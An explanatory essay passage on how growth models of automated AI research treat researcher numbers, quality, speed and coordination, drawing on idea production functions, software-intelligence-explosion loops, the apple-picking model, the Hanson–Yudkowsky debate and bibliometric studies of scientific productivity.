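# Researcher quality, speed and numbers in models of automated research

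## How growth models turn researchers into ideas

Economists and AI forecasters use models of automated research to estimate how fast technology would advance if AI systems did the inventing. Growth economists have studied for decades how the number of researchers relates to how fast technology improves, and most of these models take their central equation from that work. The forecasters have largely kept the equation and replaced the human scientists in it with AI systems.

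The idea production function relates the rate of technological progress to research effort and the current level of technology. In the usual version, research effort is simply the number of researchers. That is a reasonable shortcut when one cohort of scientists is much like the next. It is less obviously reasonable for AI systems, which may become more capable than any human scientist, think many times faster, or coordinate more easily. The effect of each difference depends on where it enters the equation.

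### The idea production function

Unlike most goods, an idea can be used by any number of people at the same time without being used up. Jones (2004), in the survey chapter *Growth and Ideas*, gives the example of a computer chip. To double its output of chips, a firm needs a second factory and a second set of workers, but it can use the same design. A new idea therefore raises the productivity of everyone who uses it, so living standards depend on the total stock of ideas, not the stock per person.

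Call that stock A, the technology level, and measure it by the productivity it gives. For AI software, A is how much capability a fixed amount of compute (computing power) yields. Call the headcount N: the number of researchers, human or AI, working at the same time. Then

change in A per year = θ × A^(1 − β) × N^λ

The constant θ (theta) sets the scale. It also includes the effect of anything about the researchers that stays the same over the period, including their average talent.

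The parallel exponent λ (lambda) governs how strongly progress responds to the number of researchers. If λ were 1, doubling the researchers would double progress. Economists usually assume it is lower, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If ten laboratories all test the same promising battery material, one publishes first, and much of what the other nine did adds nothing to the stock of ideas. If they had worked one after another, each could have started from the previous one's result. At λ = 0.5, four times the researchers make only twice the progress, and a hundred times the researchers make ten times the progress. The loss depends partly on how research is organised, since a single department whose members know what their colleagues are doing will duplicate less work than rivals who keep their plans secret.

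The remaining term, A^(1 − β), represents the effect of past discoveries on present research. Earlier discoveries can make today's researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. They can also make research harder if the obvious ideas are found first, which he compares to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. He writes the exponent as φ (phi), so φ = 1 − β, and sets λ = 1 in his simple version.

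The difficulty exponent β (beta) is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the yearly change into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × N^λ / A^β

With a constant headcount, the growth rate is proportional to A to the power minus β, so it falls as A grows whenever β is above zero. If β = 0.5 and A quadruples, each researcher adds twice as much to the stock each year as before, so in one sense research has become more productive. But the stock is four times larger, so the growth rate has halved. Growth economists usually mean this fall in the growth rate when they say ideas are getting harder to find.

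### Why steady growth has needed more and more researchers

Paul Romer's 1990 model, which brought ideas to the centre of growth theory, is the case where β is 0 and λ is 1. Ideas never get harder to find, and the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries doesn't fit this prediction, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits the record.

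In the modified version, β is above zero, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. To hold the growth rate steady, N^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. If headcount grows by n per cent a year, that happens when A grows by (λ/β) × n per cent a year. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is therefore the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of the research workforce. Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on things economists normally take as given, including population growth.

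*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known measurements. It splits growth into two factors, the effective number of researchers and the growth each researcher yields, called research productivity, and tracks both for a range of industries, products and firms. Research effort rose substantially nearly everywhere, and research productivity fell sharply.

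Their most famous case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. The doublings kept coming for decades, but keeping them coming took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end as in the early 1970s. For the United States economy as a whole, research effort has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has, if anything, slowed. Research productivity fell by a factor of about 41, or roughly 5% a year, which means that it halved about every 13 years. (The headcounts are research spending divided by a wage for skilled workers, a choice that matters if the ability of researchers has changed.)

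Both series show ideas getting harder to find at broadly similar speeds, with research productivity in chips falling by nearly 7% a year, but the returns to research were much higher in chips than in the whole economy. From 1971 to 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times, so r for chip density is near 5. For the whole economy, where productivity grew by less than 2% a year, the same kind of calculation puts r at roughly a third. Returns can be very good despite a steep fall in output per researcher if the technology improves enormously over the same period.

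Neither figure carries over to AI software, and the gap between them shows how much such estimates depend on what A measures. Steady growth also reveals only the ratio of λ to β, not the two exponents separately. The chip record fits λ = 1 with β = 0.2 as well as it fits λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1. The ratio is enough to answer some questions.

### Closing the loop

In the history above, the supply of researchers depended on births, schools and research budgets, which are outside the equation. Automation changes this, because better AI software makes it cheaper to run AI researchers, who can then improve the software further. The simplest model of this loop takes only a few lines.

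Suppose that an AI system can do everything a human AI researcher does, and that nobody adds any hardware. Write K for the fixed stock of compute on which the AI researchers run, and c for the compute that one of them needs when A is 1. If software becomes twice as efficient, each AI researcher needs half as much compute, and the same machines can run twice as many. So

N = A × K / c

The nonrival character of ideas is doing the work here. Someone has to discover an efficiency improvement only once, and then every copy can run on it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the same expression and add the human researchers to it, whose share of the total shrinks towards nothing as the copies multiply. Putting this N into the growth-rate equation gives

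growth rate of A = θ × (K/c)^λ × A^(λ − β)

Everything before the last term is constant, so whether growth speeds up or slows down as A rises depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, each improvement adds researchers faster than it uses up easy ideas, and growth accelerates. If β is larger, progress continues but the growth rate falls over time, which is a stall. If the two are equal, growth is exponential at a constant rate. Equivalently, growth accelerates when r, or λ/β, is above 1. Whitfill and Wu write this condition in Jones's notation as φ + λ > 1. In their model, it applies where extra research labour can readily substitute for extra experimental compute.

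The initial number of AI researchers doesn't affect that condition, but it matters a great deal to the speed at the start. Training a frontier system takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the training hardware can then run many copies. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, puts the number at probably hundreds of thousands, and at many millions within a few years. As a ballpark guess, the extra researchers might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to a month or two. In the equation this is a jump in N at the moment of automation, and progress could still stall after a large jump.

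### Two worked cases

Forethought illustrates the loop with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. Progress then stalls if each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and accelerates if each needs one and a half times as many.

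| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (stalling) | Months (stalling) | Papers needed (accelerating) | Months (accelerating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The workforce doubles with each doubling of efficiency, so progress slows if the number of papers needed for the next doubling more than doubles, and speeds up if it less than doubles. If the number triples, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. If it rises by half, each takes three quarters as long, and the waiting times add up to a finite sum, so the toy model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Nobody expects that to happen. The sensible reading is that progress would keep accelerating until something outside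 the model, such as a physical limit, prevented it.

Papers add up in this model, so λ is 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the work needed for the next doubling by 2^β, which makes β about 1.58 in the stalling case, where r is 0.63, and about 0.58 in the accelerating case, where r is 1.71.

Duplicated work can turn the second case into the first. If β stays at 0.58 but λ is 0.5, two AI researchers produce 1.4 papers' worth of progress a month and four produce 2. The second doubling now takes 2.1 months instead of 1.5, and the third takes 2.25. This lowers r to 0.85 and the loop stalls, even though ideas are getting harder to find at the same pace as before.

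Software can improve quickly even when progress is heading for a stall. Forethought also works through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling after automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. With r = 3 and the same start, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These figures ignore duplicated work, so Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. This equals λ/β when λ is 1. Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1, so small changes to the model can determine whether progress slows down or speeds up.

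### What a headcount leaves out

The idea that more people means more ideas is much older than the equation, and early versions were often about exceptional people. Jones traces it to William Petty, who argued in 1682 that one is more likely to find a really ingenious person among 4 million people than among 400. Edmund Phelps wrote in 1968 that he would not rerun history with half the population for fear of losing Mozart. N in the idea production function does not distinguish exceptional researchers from others. The ten-thousandth researcher counts as much as the first, apart from the reduction that λ makes for duplicated work.

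Whitfill and Wu acknowledge as a limitation that their analysis assumes homogeneous labour, with no differences in quality. Forethought assumes in its toy model that all AI researchers are equally productive and that they never become more productive, only cheaper to run. Holding productivity fixed is odd, since Forethought considers new capabilities much more important than efficiency gains in the same report. Outside the toy model, it accounts for capability by counting an improvement as one doubling of software if it raises the AI systems' total cognitive output as much as doubling their efficiency would. This works if some number of ordinary researchers can always match one better researcher, but it isn't clear that they can.

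Speed also becomes a number of researchers. When Forethought counts AI copies, it assumes that developers use efficiency gains to run more copies, not to run each one faster. It also considers the opposite concern, that early systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of a human expert's. It converts these systems to human equivalents, so 10 million of them would do the work of a few thousand experts. But making one researcher think twice as fast doesn't add a second who might duplicate the work, so there is no obvious reason to apply λ to the gain.

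These models hold λ constant whoever is doing the research. The parameter describes how much effort researchers waste by working in parallel, which in human science depends on secrecy, rivalry and how long it takes to read each other's work. Thousands of copies of one AI system might waste less, because each could read the others' notes immediately, or more, if they think alike and all pursue the same idea.

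The headcount-only loop therefore omits three ways AI researchers could differ from the humans they replace. The first is quality, or how much progress each one makes with the same time and experiments. The second is serial speed, or how much thinking each one completes in a calendar day relative to a human. The third is coordination, or how much of their parallel work adds to the stock of ideas.

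## What a better researcher is, and three ways to model it

Researcher quality is harder to put into the idea production function than headcount, because people mean different things by it. One chemist runs twice as many reactions a week as her colleagues. Another runs no more than they do but is better at picking the reactions that turn out to matter. Occasionally, someone has an idea that the rest of the field would not have reached in a lifetime. Most good researchers combine these strengths, and counts of their papers and citations do little to separate them. But each meaning belongs in a different place in the equation, which determines how many ordinary researchers it takes to match a good one.

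### Inside or outside the exponent

Write q for the quality of the average researcher, with q = 1 for an ordinary one. If a better researcher simply does more of the same work, one with q = 2 counts as two people:

growth rate of A = θ × (qN)^λ / A^β

The exponent here applies to quality, so the penalty for duplicated work does too. A chemist who runs twice as many reactions, but picks them the way everyone else does, will repeat a rival's experiment about as often as two chemists would.

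Choosing better is another matter. Richard Hamming, as Iyer recounts in *Does AI speed up research?*, would ask other scientists to name the biggest open problem in their field, and then to say what they themselves were doing. Suppose everyone in a field learned to pick projects worth twice as much. They would get in each other's way as much as before, but whatever was left after the duplication would be worth double. Quality then multiplies progress directly:

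growth rate of A = θ × q × N^λ / A^β

If q is constant, θ already includes its effect. The AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, has a related quantity called research taste, the value a researcher gains per experiment.

The two forms differ greatly when λ is well below 1. If λ is 0.5 and quality is inside the exponent, making researchers four times better doubles progress, as would four times the headcount. If quality is outside the exponent, progress rises fourfold, which would otherwise take 16 times the headcount, because 16^0.5 = 4. In general, multiplying quality by q is equivalent to multiplying headcount by q if quality is inside the exponent, and by q^(1/λ) if it is outside. If λ were 0.3, fourfold quality outside the exponent would be equivalent to about 100 times the headcount. If λ were 1, the two forms would be the same.

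Putting quality outside the exponent may slightly overstate the benefit of good judgement. If every researcher has excellent taste, they may all choose to work on the same most promising problem. Duplication would then increase with q and cancel part of the gain.

Neither form can represent an idea that ordinary researchers cannot find at all. To represent one, a model has to let quality determine which ideas a researcher can find. Adding ordinary researchers then speeds up the search among the ideas they can find, but doesn't help with the rest, because each researcher's chance of finding one of those is zero.

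| What quality changes | Growth rate of A | Headcount that matches fourfold quality at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of ordinary output | θ × (qN)^λ / A^β | 4 times |
| Choice of problems and experiments | θ × q × N^λ / A^β | 16 times |
| Which ideas are within reach | As for ordinary researchers, until the reachable ideas run out | No number, for ideas out of reach |

### The best of many draws

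The exchange rate between quality and numbers also depends on how much ideas vary in value. Suppose each researcher proposes one idea, testing all the ideas takes few resources, and the field uses only the best. Adding researchers then gives the field more draws from a distribution of ideas, while making researchers better improves the distribution.

If the value of ideas follows a normal distribution, the expected best of 100 ideas is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 10,000 is about 3.85. A hundredfold increase in headcount therefore raises the expected best by about 1.35 standard deviations. A hundred researchers whose average idea is better by that amount do as well as 10,000 ordinary ones. That is a big improvement but hardly a superhuman one, since their typical idea would rank at about the 91st percentile of ordinary ideas.

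The larger the field, the larger the multiple of researchers needed to match a given shift in quality. Extreme values of a normal distribution are so rare that going from 10,000 ideas to a million raises the best idea's expected quality by only about one standard deviation. A field with 10,000 researchers would need more than 500 times as many to match the same shift of 1.35.

Variety helps too. If 100 researchers have ideas that are no better on average but spread about 54% more widely, their best idea is as good as the best from 10,000 ordinary researchers. Their worst ideas are also worse, but nobody has to use them. All this depends on ideas being quick and easy to test. If evaluating an idea takes a month of experiments, 9,900 extra proposals mostly add work, and recognising bad ideas early becomes a large part of what makes a researcher good.

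The value of ideas may follow a Pareto distribution rather than a bell curve. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an idea is worth more than x is proportional to x^(−α), so enormous values are rare, but much less rare than under a bell curve. The smaller the tail exponent α (alpha), the heavier the tail. As long as α is above 1, the expected value of the best of n ideas grows roughly as n^(1/α). Multiplying headcount by 100 therefore makes the best idea about 10 times as valuable if α = 2, and about 4.6 times as valuable if α = 3.

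Adding a fixed amount to the value of every idea worked well under the normal distribution, but it soon becomes trivial beside gains of this size. To keep up, quality has to multiply the value of ideas. If it multiplies every value by q, matching it takes q^α times as many researchers, so at α = 2 fourfold quality is again equivalent to 16 times as many researchers. This matches the earlier figure because the value of the best idea is proportional to q × n^(1/α), which has the same form as the model with quality outside the exponent, with 1/α in place of λ. Unlike in the normal case, the multiple of researchers needed to match a given q is the same for a large field as for a small one.

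Heavy tails therefore favour large numbers more than a bell curve does. But researchers might also be better because their own distribution has a heavier tail, perhaps because they attempt stranger things. The expected best of 100 ideas with α = 2 matches that of about 2,200 ideas with α = 3, which is a 22-fold advantage. For 10,000 ideas, the matching number is about 2.2 million, an advantage of more than 200-fold.

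### Ideas out of reach

Under either distribution, enough ordinary researchers can eventually match any group of better ones. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe a case in which no number of ordinary researchers is enough. Both work at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and they were thinking of AI agents that could improve on parts of the best human work but not replace the humans.

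In their model, ideas are apples on a tree. Humans can pick any apple, given time, while agents can pick only those in the lowest part, which holds a fraction h of the apples. For each unit of money spent, humans find unpicked apples at rate r_H, and agents find the ones within their reach at rate r_A. After spending x_H on humans and x_A on agents, the fraction of apples still on the tree is

h × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

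The left-hand term represents the low apples, which both humans and agents pick, and the right-hand term represents the high apples, where spending on agents makes no difference.

Suppose the tree has 100 apples, half of them low, and agents find apples five times as fast for the same spending. Set the unit of spending so that r_H is 1.

| Units spent | Apples picked by agents alone | Apples picked by humans alone |
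|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 36 | 22 |
| 0.66 | 48 | 48 |
| 1.32 | 50 | 73 |
| 3 | 50 | 95 |

The agents start much faster, the humans catch up at 0.66 units, and after that more spending on agents achieves almost nothing. Cunningham and Shetty use the crossing point to measure an agent's ability by how much human work it can match. They thought the agents of March 2026 could improve leading algorithms by about as much as a week of professional work would. Elsewhere in the same note they put it at around a month, on what they admit is a very loose reading of the evidence. Running the agent a second time does not yield a second week's progress, because it searches among the same easy improvements.

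They also translate the model into the equation that Jones proposed. With humans alone, the model and the equation agree, and A grows as cumulative research effort to the power 1/β. With agents alone, the fraction of apples remaining never falls below 1 − h, so A has a ceiling. In the example above, an unlimited budget for agents is equivalent to 0.69 units of human work.

A single technology level can't capture this. Suppose people have picked 50 apples from each of two trees, taking all the low apples from the first and picking evenly from the second. Both trees have the same A, but agents can pick no apples from the first and 25 from the second. The order of work matters for the same reason. If humans spend one unit before the agents start, the agents find 18 low apples instead of 50. But 18 apples remain on the tree when the agents finish, whereas at least 50 would remain if they had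 started on a fresh tree.

The best plan is to pay for agents first and then go back to humans. In the example, this means spending 0.28 units on agents, enough to pick three-quarters of the low apples, and everything after that on humans. Progress jumps, then returns to its earlier proportional pace until somebody builds an agent with a longer reach. In the usual models, by contrast, better AI either multiplies the productivity of human researchers or adds more researchers of human ability, and both give a lasting acceleration.

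Cunningham and Shetty draw their examples partly from a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Muon, a new training method that came from original research by humans, cut the time by 21%. Two patches from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9% by routine means. The comparison favors Muon because it arrived in October 2024, when a run still took half an hour, while the AI patches are recent and came after competitors had already found many improvements.

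A low apple in the model is by definition one that an agent can pick, so the model cannot explain why agents fall short. Iyer takes the model to imply that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. That is possible, but an agent's reach could just as well depend on how much it costs to test its ideas. Cunningham and Shetty suspect this is the case for the main training run of a large AI model, where testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive.

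The model's most important assumption may be that picking one apple never brings another within reach. The authors mention this as one reason real progress would be smoother than the model predicts. If every human discovery opened up several easy improvements, agents might never run out of work, and the ceiling on their contribution would keep rising.

When the agents are better researchers than humans, the humans run out of apples instead. In a second version of the model, which covers this case, each generation of agents picks every apple within its reach, and the harvest determines how tall the next generation is. Suppose each apple adds k to the agents' height, and there are f apples per unit of height just above their current reach. Agents that grow by one unit can then pick f more apples, which add k × f units to the next generation's height. If k × f is above 1, each gain in height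 is larger than the last, and the process sustains itself without human help.

This condition plays the same role as r > 1 in the simple loop. But r is one number for the whole history of a technology, whereas apples can be dense at one height and sparse a little higher, so a loop could run for several generations and then stop. Cunningham and Shetty call this version only a proof of concept, and nobody has measured f.

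### Geniuses and routine workers

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) apply the limit on reach to ordinary human workers instead. They ask how an organisation should divide questions between routine workers, scarce human geniuses and an unlimited supply of AI geniuses.

Questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, and everyone knows the answer to only one, in the middle. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, so uncertainty grows in proportion to the distance d from the known one. A routine worker extrapolates from the known answer. The value of the result is 1 − d/s, which falls to zero at a cut-off distance s. Beyond s, a routine worker does better to give no answer. A genius can work out the exact answer to any question, but the effort increases with the square of the distance, so the value is 1 − η × d², where η (eta) sets how much effort it takes to create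 new knowledge.

With s = 0.25 and η = 2, a genius adds 0.38 to what a routine worker would have achieved at a distance of 0.1. The gain is 0.875 at the cut-off and 0.5 at the far end of the line. A manager with only a few geniuses should therefore send them to the questions where routine workers first become useless, and leave the remotest ones for later. (For some other values, the best place is slightly inside the cut-off.)

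When AI geniuses are cheap, human geniuses move to the most distant questions and AI takes the rest. This follows directly from the authors' assumption that AI is at best as efficient as a human genius, with an η at least as high, which makes the human advantage grow with distance. If AI had the lower η, humans would have no advantage anywhere and would be furthest behind on the most distant questions.

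The abstract says that AI may completely displace routine workers if its efficiency approaches that of human geniuses. The model's condition is much weaker, because displacement happens whenever η for AI is no higher than 1/s². In the example above, 1/s² is 16, so AI geniuses could have eight times the human cost parameter and still take over all the routine work. The model leaves out wages and the price of computing, either of which might save some routine jobs.

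Geniuses and routine workers differ only in degree inside the cut-off, but outside it routine workers achieve nothing, however many there are. This usefully shows how the different meanings of quality can fit together in one person, but the model has no growth rate. By assumption, the knowledge that geniuses create answers the question at hand and never joins the stock on which later workers build, so the model can't show how much faster technology would advance if geniuses were plentiful.

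### Whether better brains or greater numbers made the difference

Both models assume that some ideas are beyond some researchers. The most familiar evidence is that chimpanzees don't do science. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to argue that the number of artificial researchers is the least interesting thing about them.

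Yudkowsky was arguing against the economist Robin Hanson, who had modelled an economy of software copies of human brains. In Hanson's model, growth speeds up because copying skilled workers is easy. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone with a fixed amount of computing power could also run faster minds, larger minds or better-designed minds. He ranked better design highest, size and speed in between, and more minds lowest. His main reason was that no number of chimpanzees can match the intellectual output of one human.

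The human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but Yudkowsky thought that most of the difference in intelligence came from how the brain works. He argued that evolution can change an organ's size quickly, so if size had been enough, human intelligence would have evolved much sooner. He also argued that if extra thinking had been of little further use to our ancestors, a more efficient brain would have shrunk, since it could have done the same work on less food. The brain grew instead, so he concluded that better design must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. He conceded that we can learn very little from this about the size of the returns, and that some of his comparisons involved "considerable handwaving".

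Yudkowsky gave the example of a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. He was apparently reading the team's discussion forums during the game, though, and Yudkowsky added a note saying that this substantially weakened the evidence that one excellent mind can beat thousands of lesser ones.

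A bigger problem with the chimpanzee comparison, which Yudkowsky discussed at length, is that humans are also far more numerous than chimpanzees and far better at passing on what they learn. After the two men debated in 2011, Hanson argued in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the key human advantage was the ability to accumulate insights through culture. Culture is of little use until there is enough of it, so a modest difference between brains could put one species above the threshold and leave another below it. On this account, humans dominate chimpanzees without having a radically better kind of brain.

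Hanson claimed more broadly that most of the value of innovation comes from many small contributions. Yudkowsky quoted an early version of this argument in a 1998 mailing-list reply to him. If half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, Hanson wrote, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. In a later Overcoming Bias post, he described intelligence as our name for being good at many mental tasks. He argued that this probably takes thousands of good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it. He compared hoping to invent superintelligence in one project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 trying to forge "industry" by himself.

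Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about different things. Hanson mainly disputed the idea that one small project could outgrow the rest of the world within weeks, and he accepted that smarter machines might greatly increase economic growth. When he read a draft of Yudkowsky's report, he replied that every model leaves out important things, so leaving better minds out of a formal model didn't mean he thought their effects were negligible. Yudkowsky agreed that all models have omissions, but thought this one would predictably make Hanson's estimates too low.

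Many small contributions are compatible with a high q. A researcher who finds each small improvement in half the time is twice as productive whether a technology needs ten improvements or ten thousand. Hanson's argument is a stronger objection to treating quality as reach, because plenty of people could usually have found each small improvement. It also casts doubt on using a single q for every area. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he suggested that intelligence is fragmented much as the economy is divided into industries, so a key insight in one area would not bring an advantage in all the others.

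In his answer, Yudkowsky accepted that language, and perhaps abstract thought, had been thresholds that a species crosses only once. But he doubted that a species as young as ours had already crossed all the important ones, or that humans could already grasp everything worth grasping. Many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra. Given immortality and unlimited paper, such a person could in principle reproduce a great mathematician's discoveries by simulating the mathematician's brain by hand. The person would still not understand the algebra, and the simulation would need more paper than any research budget could buy.

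## How unequal researchers' output is, and what that measures

Humans and chimpanzees are so different that comparing them reveals little about how far one human researcher can outperform another. Publication records are better evidence, and they differ enormously between researchers. These differences may reflect luck, money, colleagues and how long someone stays in the job, as well as q, the quality of a researcher.

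### Counting papers

Lotka (1926), in *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, counted the entries under each name beginning with A or B in a ten-year index of chemistry papers. Adding up his table gives the following shares.

| Entries per author | Authors | Share of authors | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,991 | 58% | 17% |
| 2 to 6 | 2,154 | 31% | 28% |
| 7 to 30 | 675 | 10% | 38% |
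| More than 30 | 71 | 1% | 17% |

The 71 most prolific chemists had nearly as many entries between them as the 3,991 who had one each. Lotka summarised the pattern as an inverse square law, in which the number of people with n contributions is about 1/n² of the number with one. The share of authors with more than n papers then falls roughly as 1/n, so the tail exponent α is about 1, which is a very heavy tail. The law describes papers per person, not the value of ideas. Lotka found almost the same pattern among 1,325 contributors to physics in a history that listed only outstanding work, so trivial papers probably don't explain it.

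The exact exponent is less certain. Lotka fitted his law only to the less productive part of each dataset. In *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, Bensman and Smolinsky (2016) calculate that he left out 17% of the chemistry entries and 13% of the physics entries, all from the most prolific people. They add that statisticians now distrust his method of fitting a straight line to logarithms. The shares in the table don't depend on his fit.

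An index of authors also leaves out everyone who published nothing. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, avoided this by studying the staff of research laboratories. He found that some people published at least 50 times as fast as others, a far larger difference than in how fast people run a mile or talk. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, reproduced a typical example from this work. In that example, more than a third of the staff had published nothing in four years, and a very small fraction had written a large part of the papers.

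### Eight modest advantages

Shockley's explanation doesn't require geniuses. As the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* recounts, he suggested that producing a paper means clearing eight hurdles. A researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes a journal asks for. If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, and so on, then

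rate of publication ∝ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈

Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight steps publishes 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. Someone with the same advantage at only four steps publishes about 5 times as much. Someone who always fails at one step publishes nothing, however good they are at the other seven.

This would also explain why output in Shockley's laboratories roughly followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm followed a bell curve. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve.

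The 26-fold advantage requires a researcher to be better at every step, and such people may be rare. Suppose that one standard deviation in each ability multiplies output by 1.5. If the abilities vary independently, one standard deviation in output is a factor of only about 3.1, because most people who are good at one step are ordinary at others. If the abilities always go together, it is a factor of 26. The better researcher's chance of success at each step is 1.5 times the ordinary colleague's and cannot exceed 1, so the colleague can succeed at each step at most two-thirds of the time and turn at most 4% of attempts into papers.

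Five of the eight hurdles come after the researcher has recognised a worthwhile result. If only the first three matter for making discoveries, the better researcher makes about 3.4 times as many discoveries as the colleague but publishes 26 times as many papers. The papers the colleague never publishes are a loss to science, but a co-author who pushed for publication could recover many of them.

### A stable factor and a lot of luck

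Counting papers also gives a minor correction the same weight as a breakthrough. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, instead counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. From 236,884 authors in the Physical Review journals, they selected 2,887 who had published regularly for at least 20 years.

A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Physicists tend to publish their best-known work early or in mid-career only because they write more papers then. But chance alone could not explain the differences between physicists. Those whose other papers did well also tended to have bigger hits, and drawing everyone's papers from a common pool could not reproduce this pattern.

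Sinatra and colleagues therefore modelled the citations to a paper as Q × p, where Q is a constant for each scientist and p is luck, drawn from the same distribution for everyone. The variance of the logarithm was 0.21 for Q and 0.93 for p, so luck accounts for about four-fifths of the variation between papers. A physicist one standard deviation above the typical Q receives about 1.6 times as many citations per paper as a typical physicist, and one in a thousand receives at least four times as many. This fourfold gap is close to the 3.7-fold gap in research taste that the AI Futures Model uses between top and median researchers. It is far below Shockley's 50-fold gap, but Shockley counted papers and compared the most productive people with the least.

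A modest advantage in Q can still be very hard to match by writing more papers. According to the model, the most cited of 100 papers by a physicist with a Q of 1.2 will receive about 30 citations, compared with 250 for a physicist with a Q of 10. If luck varies as much as Sinatra and colleagues estimate, the physicist with the lower Q would need to write several hundred thousand papers to produce one as highly cited as the other's best.

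Q was also stable over a career. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the difference in Q between the first and second halves of their careers was within the range expected from chance. Q identified Nobel laureates better than the number of papers or total citations did.

Q can be stable without measuring ability. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected other characteristics of a scientist, and they don't know how far it depends on education, institution or the size of the research community. Simkin argued in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) that a high Q is more likely to reflect skill at marketing than better work. He pointed out in *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel* (2021) that the mathematician Andrew Wiles is not among the 100,000 most-cited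 scientists. But mathematicians receive fewer citations than most scientists, and Q compares physicists with each other, so this example counts less against Q than it seems to.

His other, more serious objection is that scientists copy perhaps 80% of their citations from the reference lists of other papers, so a paper that gets more citations early tends to keep getting more. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), he showed that an extended version of this copying process could also explain why some scientists have many highly cited papers, without any differences in talent.

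### How luck can compound

Luck cannot produce anything like Lotka's table if each success is independent of the last. His chemists averaged 3.3 entries each, and 250 of them reached 16 entries in ten years. If all the chemists had been equally likely to publish at any given time, practically none would have reached 16.

Luck can also build on itself through cumulative advantage, in which an early success brings recognition and resources that make the next success more likely. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel line that those who have will be given more. Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, showed that such a process can produce an inverse square law as a limiting case, so a group of equally able people could end up with very unequal records. Lotka had warned that one can infer little or nothing about causes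 from the form of his curve.

The best evidence that this happens in real careers comes from a Dutch grant programme for young researchers. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) reports that Bol and colleagues compared applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners accumulated more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers. The two groups were ranked so closely that a difference in ability is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison measures funding, and discoveries need not increase in proportion to it.

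*Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time* (2009) treats the shrinking gaps between an author's successive papers in a journal as a sign of cumulative advantage, but they can be explained without it. In *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, the average gap between the first and second papers is three years, and later gaps are shorter. Only prolific authors ever reach a tenth paper in *Nature*, so the later gaps would be shorter even if nobody sped up.

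Citations per paper don't fit a simple version of the story either. If fame greatly increased them, a physicist's papers should be cited more after the biggest hit than before it, but Sinatra and colleagues found no such difference. The number of papers does fit, since high-impact physicists published almost three times as many a year late in their careers as at the start, while the increase for low-impact ones was modest. Success could produce this pattern by bringing grants and students, although able people might also speed up without them. An advantage that someone has before their first paper, such as a well-connected supervisor, would raise Q from the beginning, just as talent would.

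### Whose work it is, and who stays

The most prolific chemist in Lotka's data was Emil Abderhalden, a Swiss biochemist with 346 entries in ten years, or one every ten and a half days. Lotka remarked that nobody does this unassisted. He had credited every joint paper to the senior author, so the work of a whole laboratory could appear under one name.

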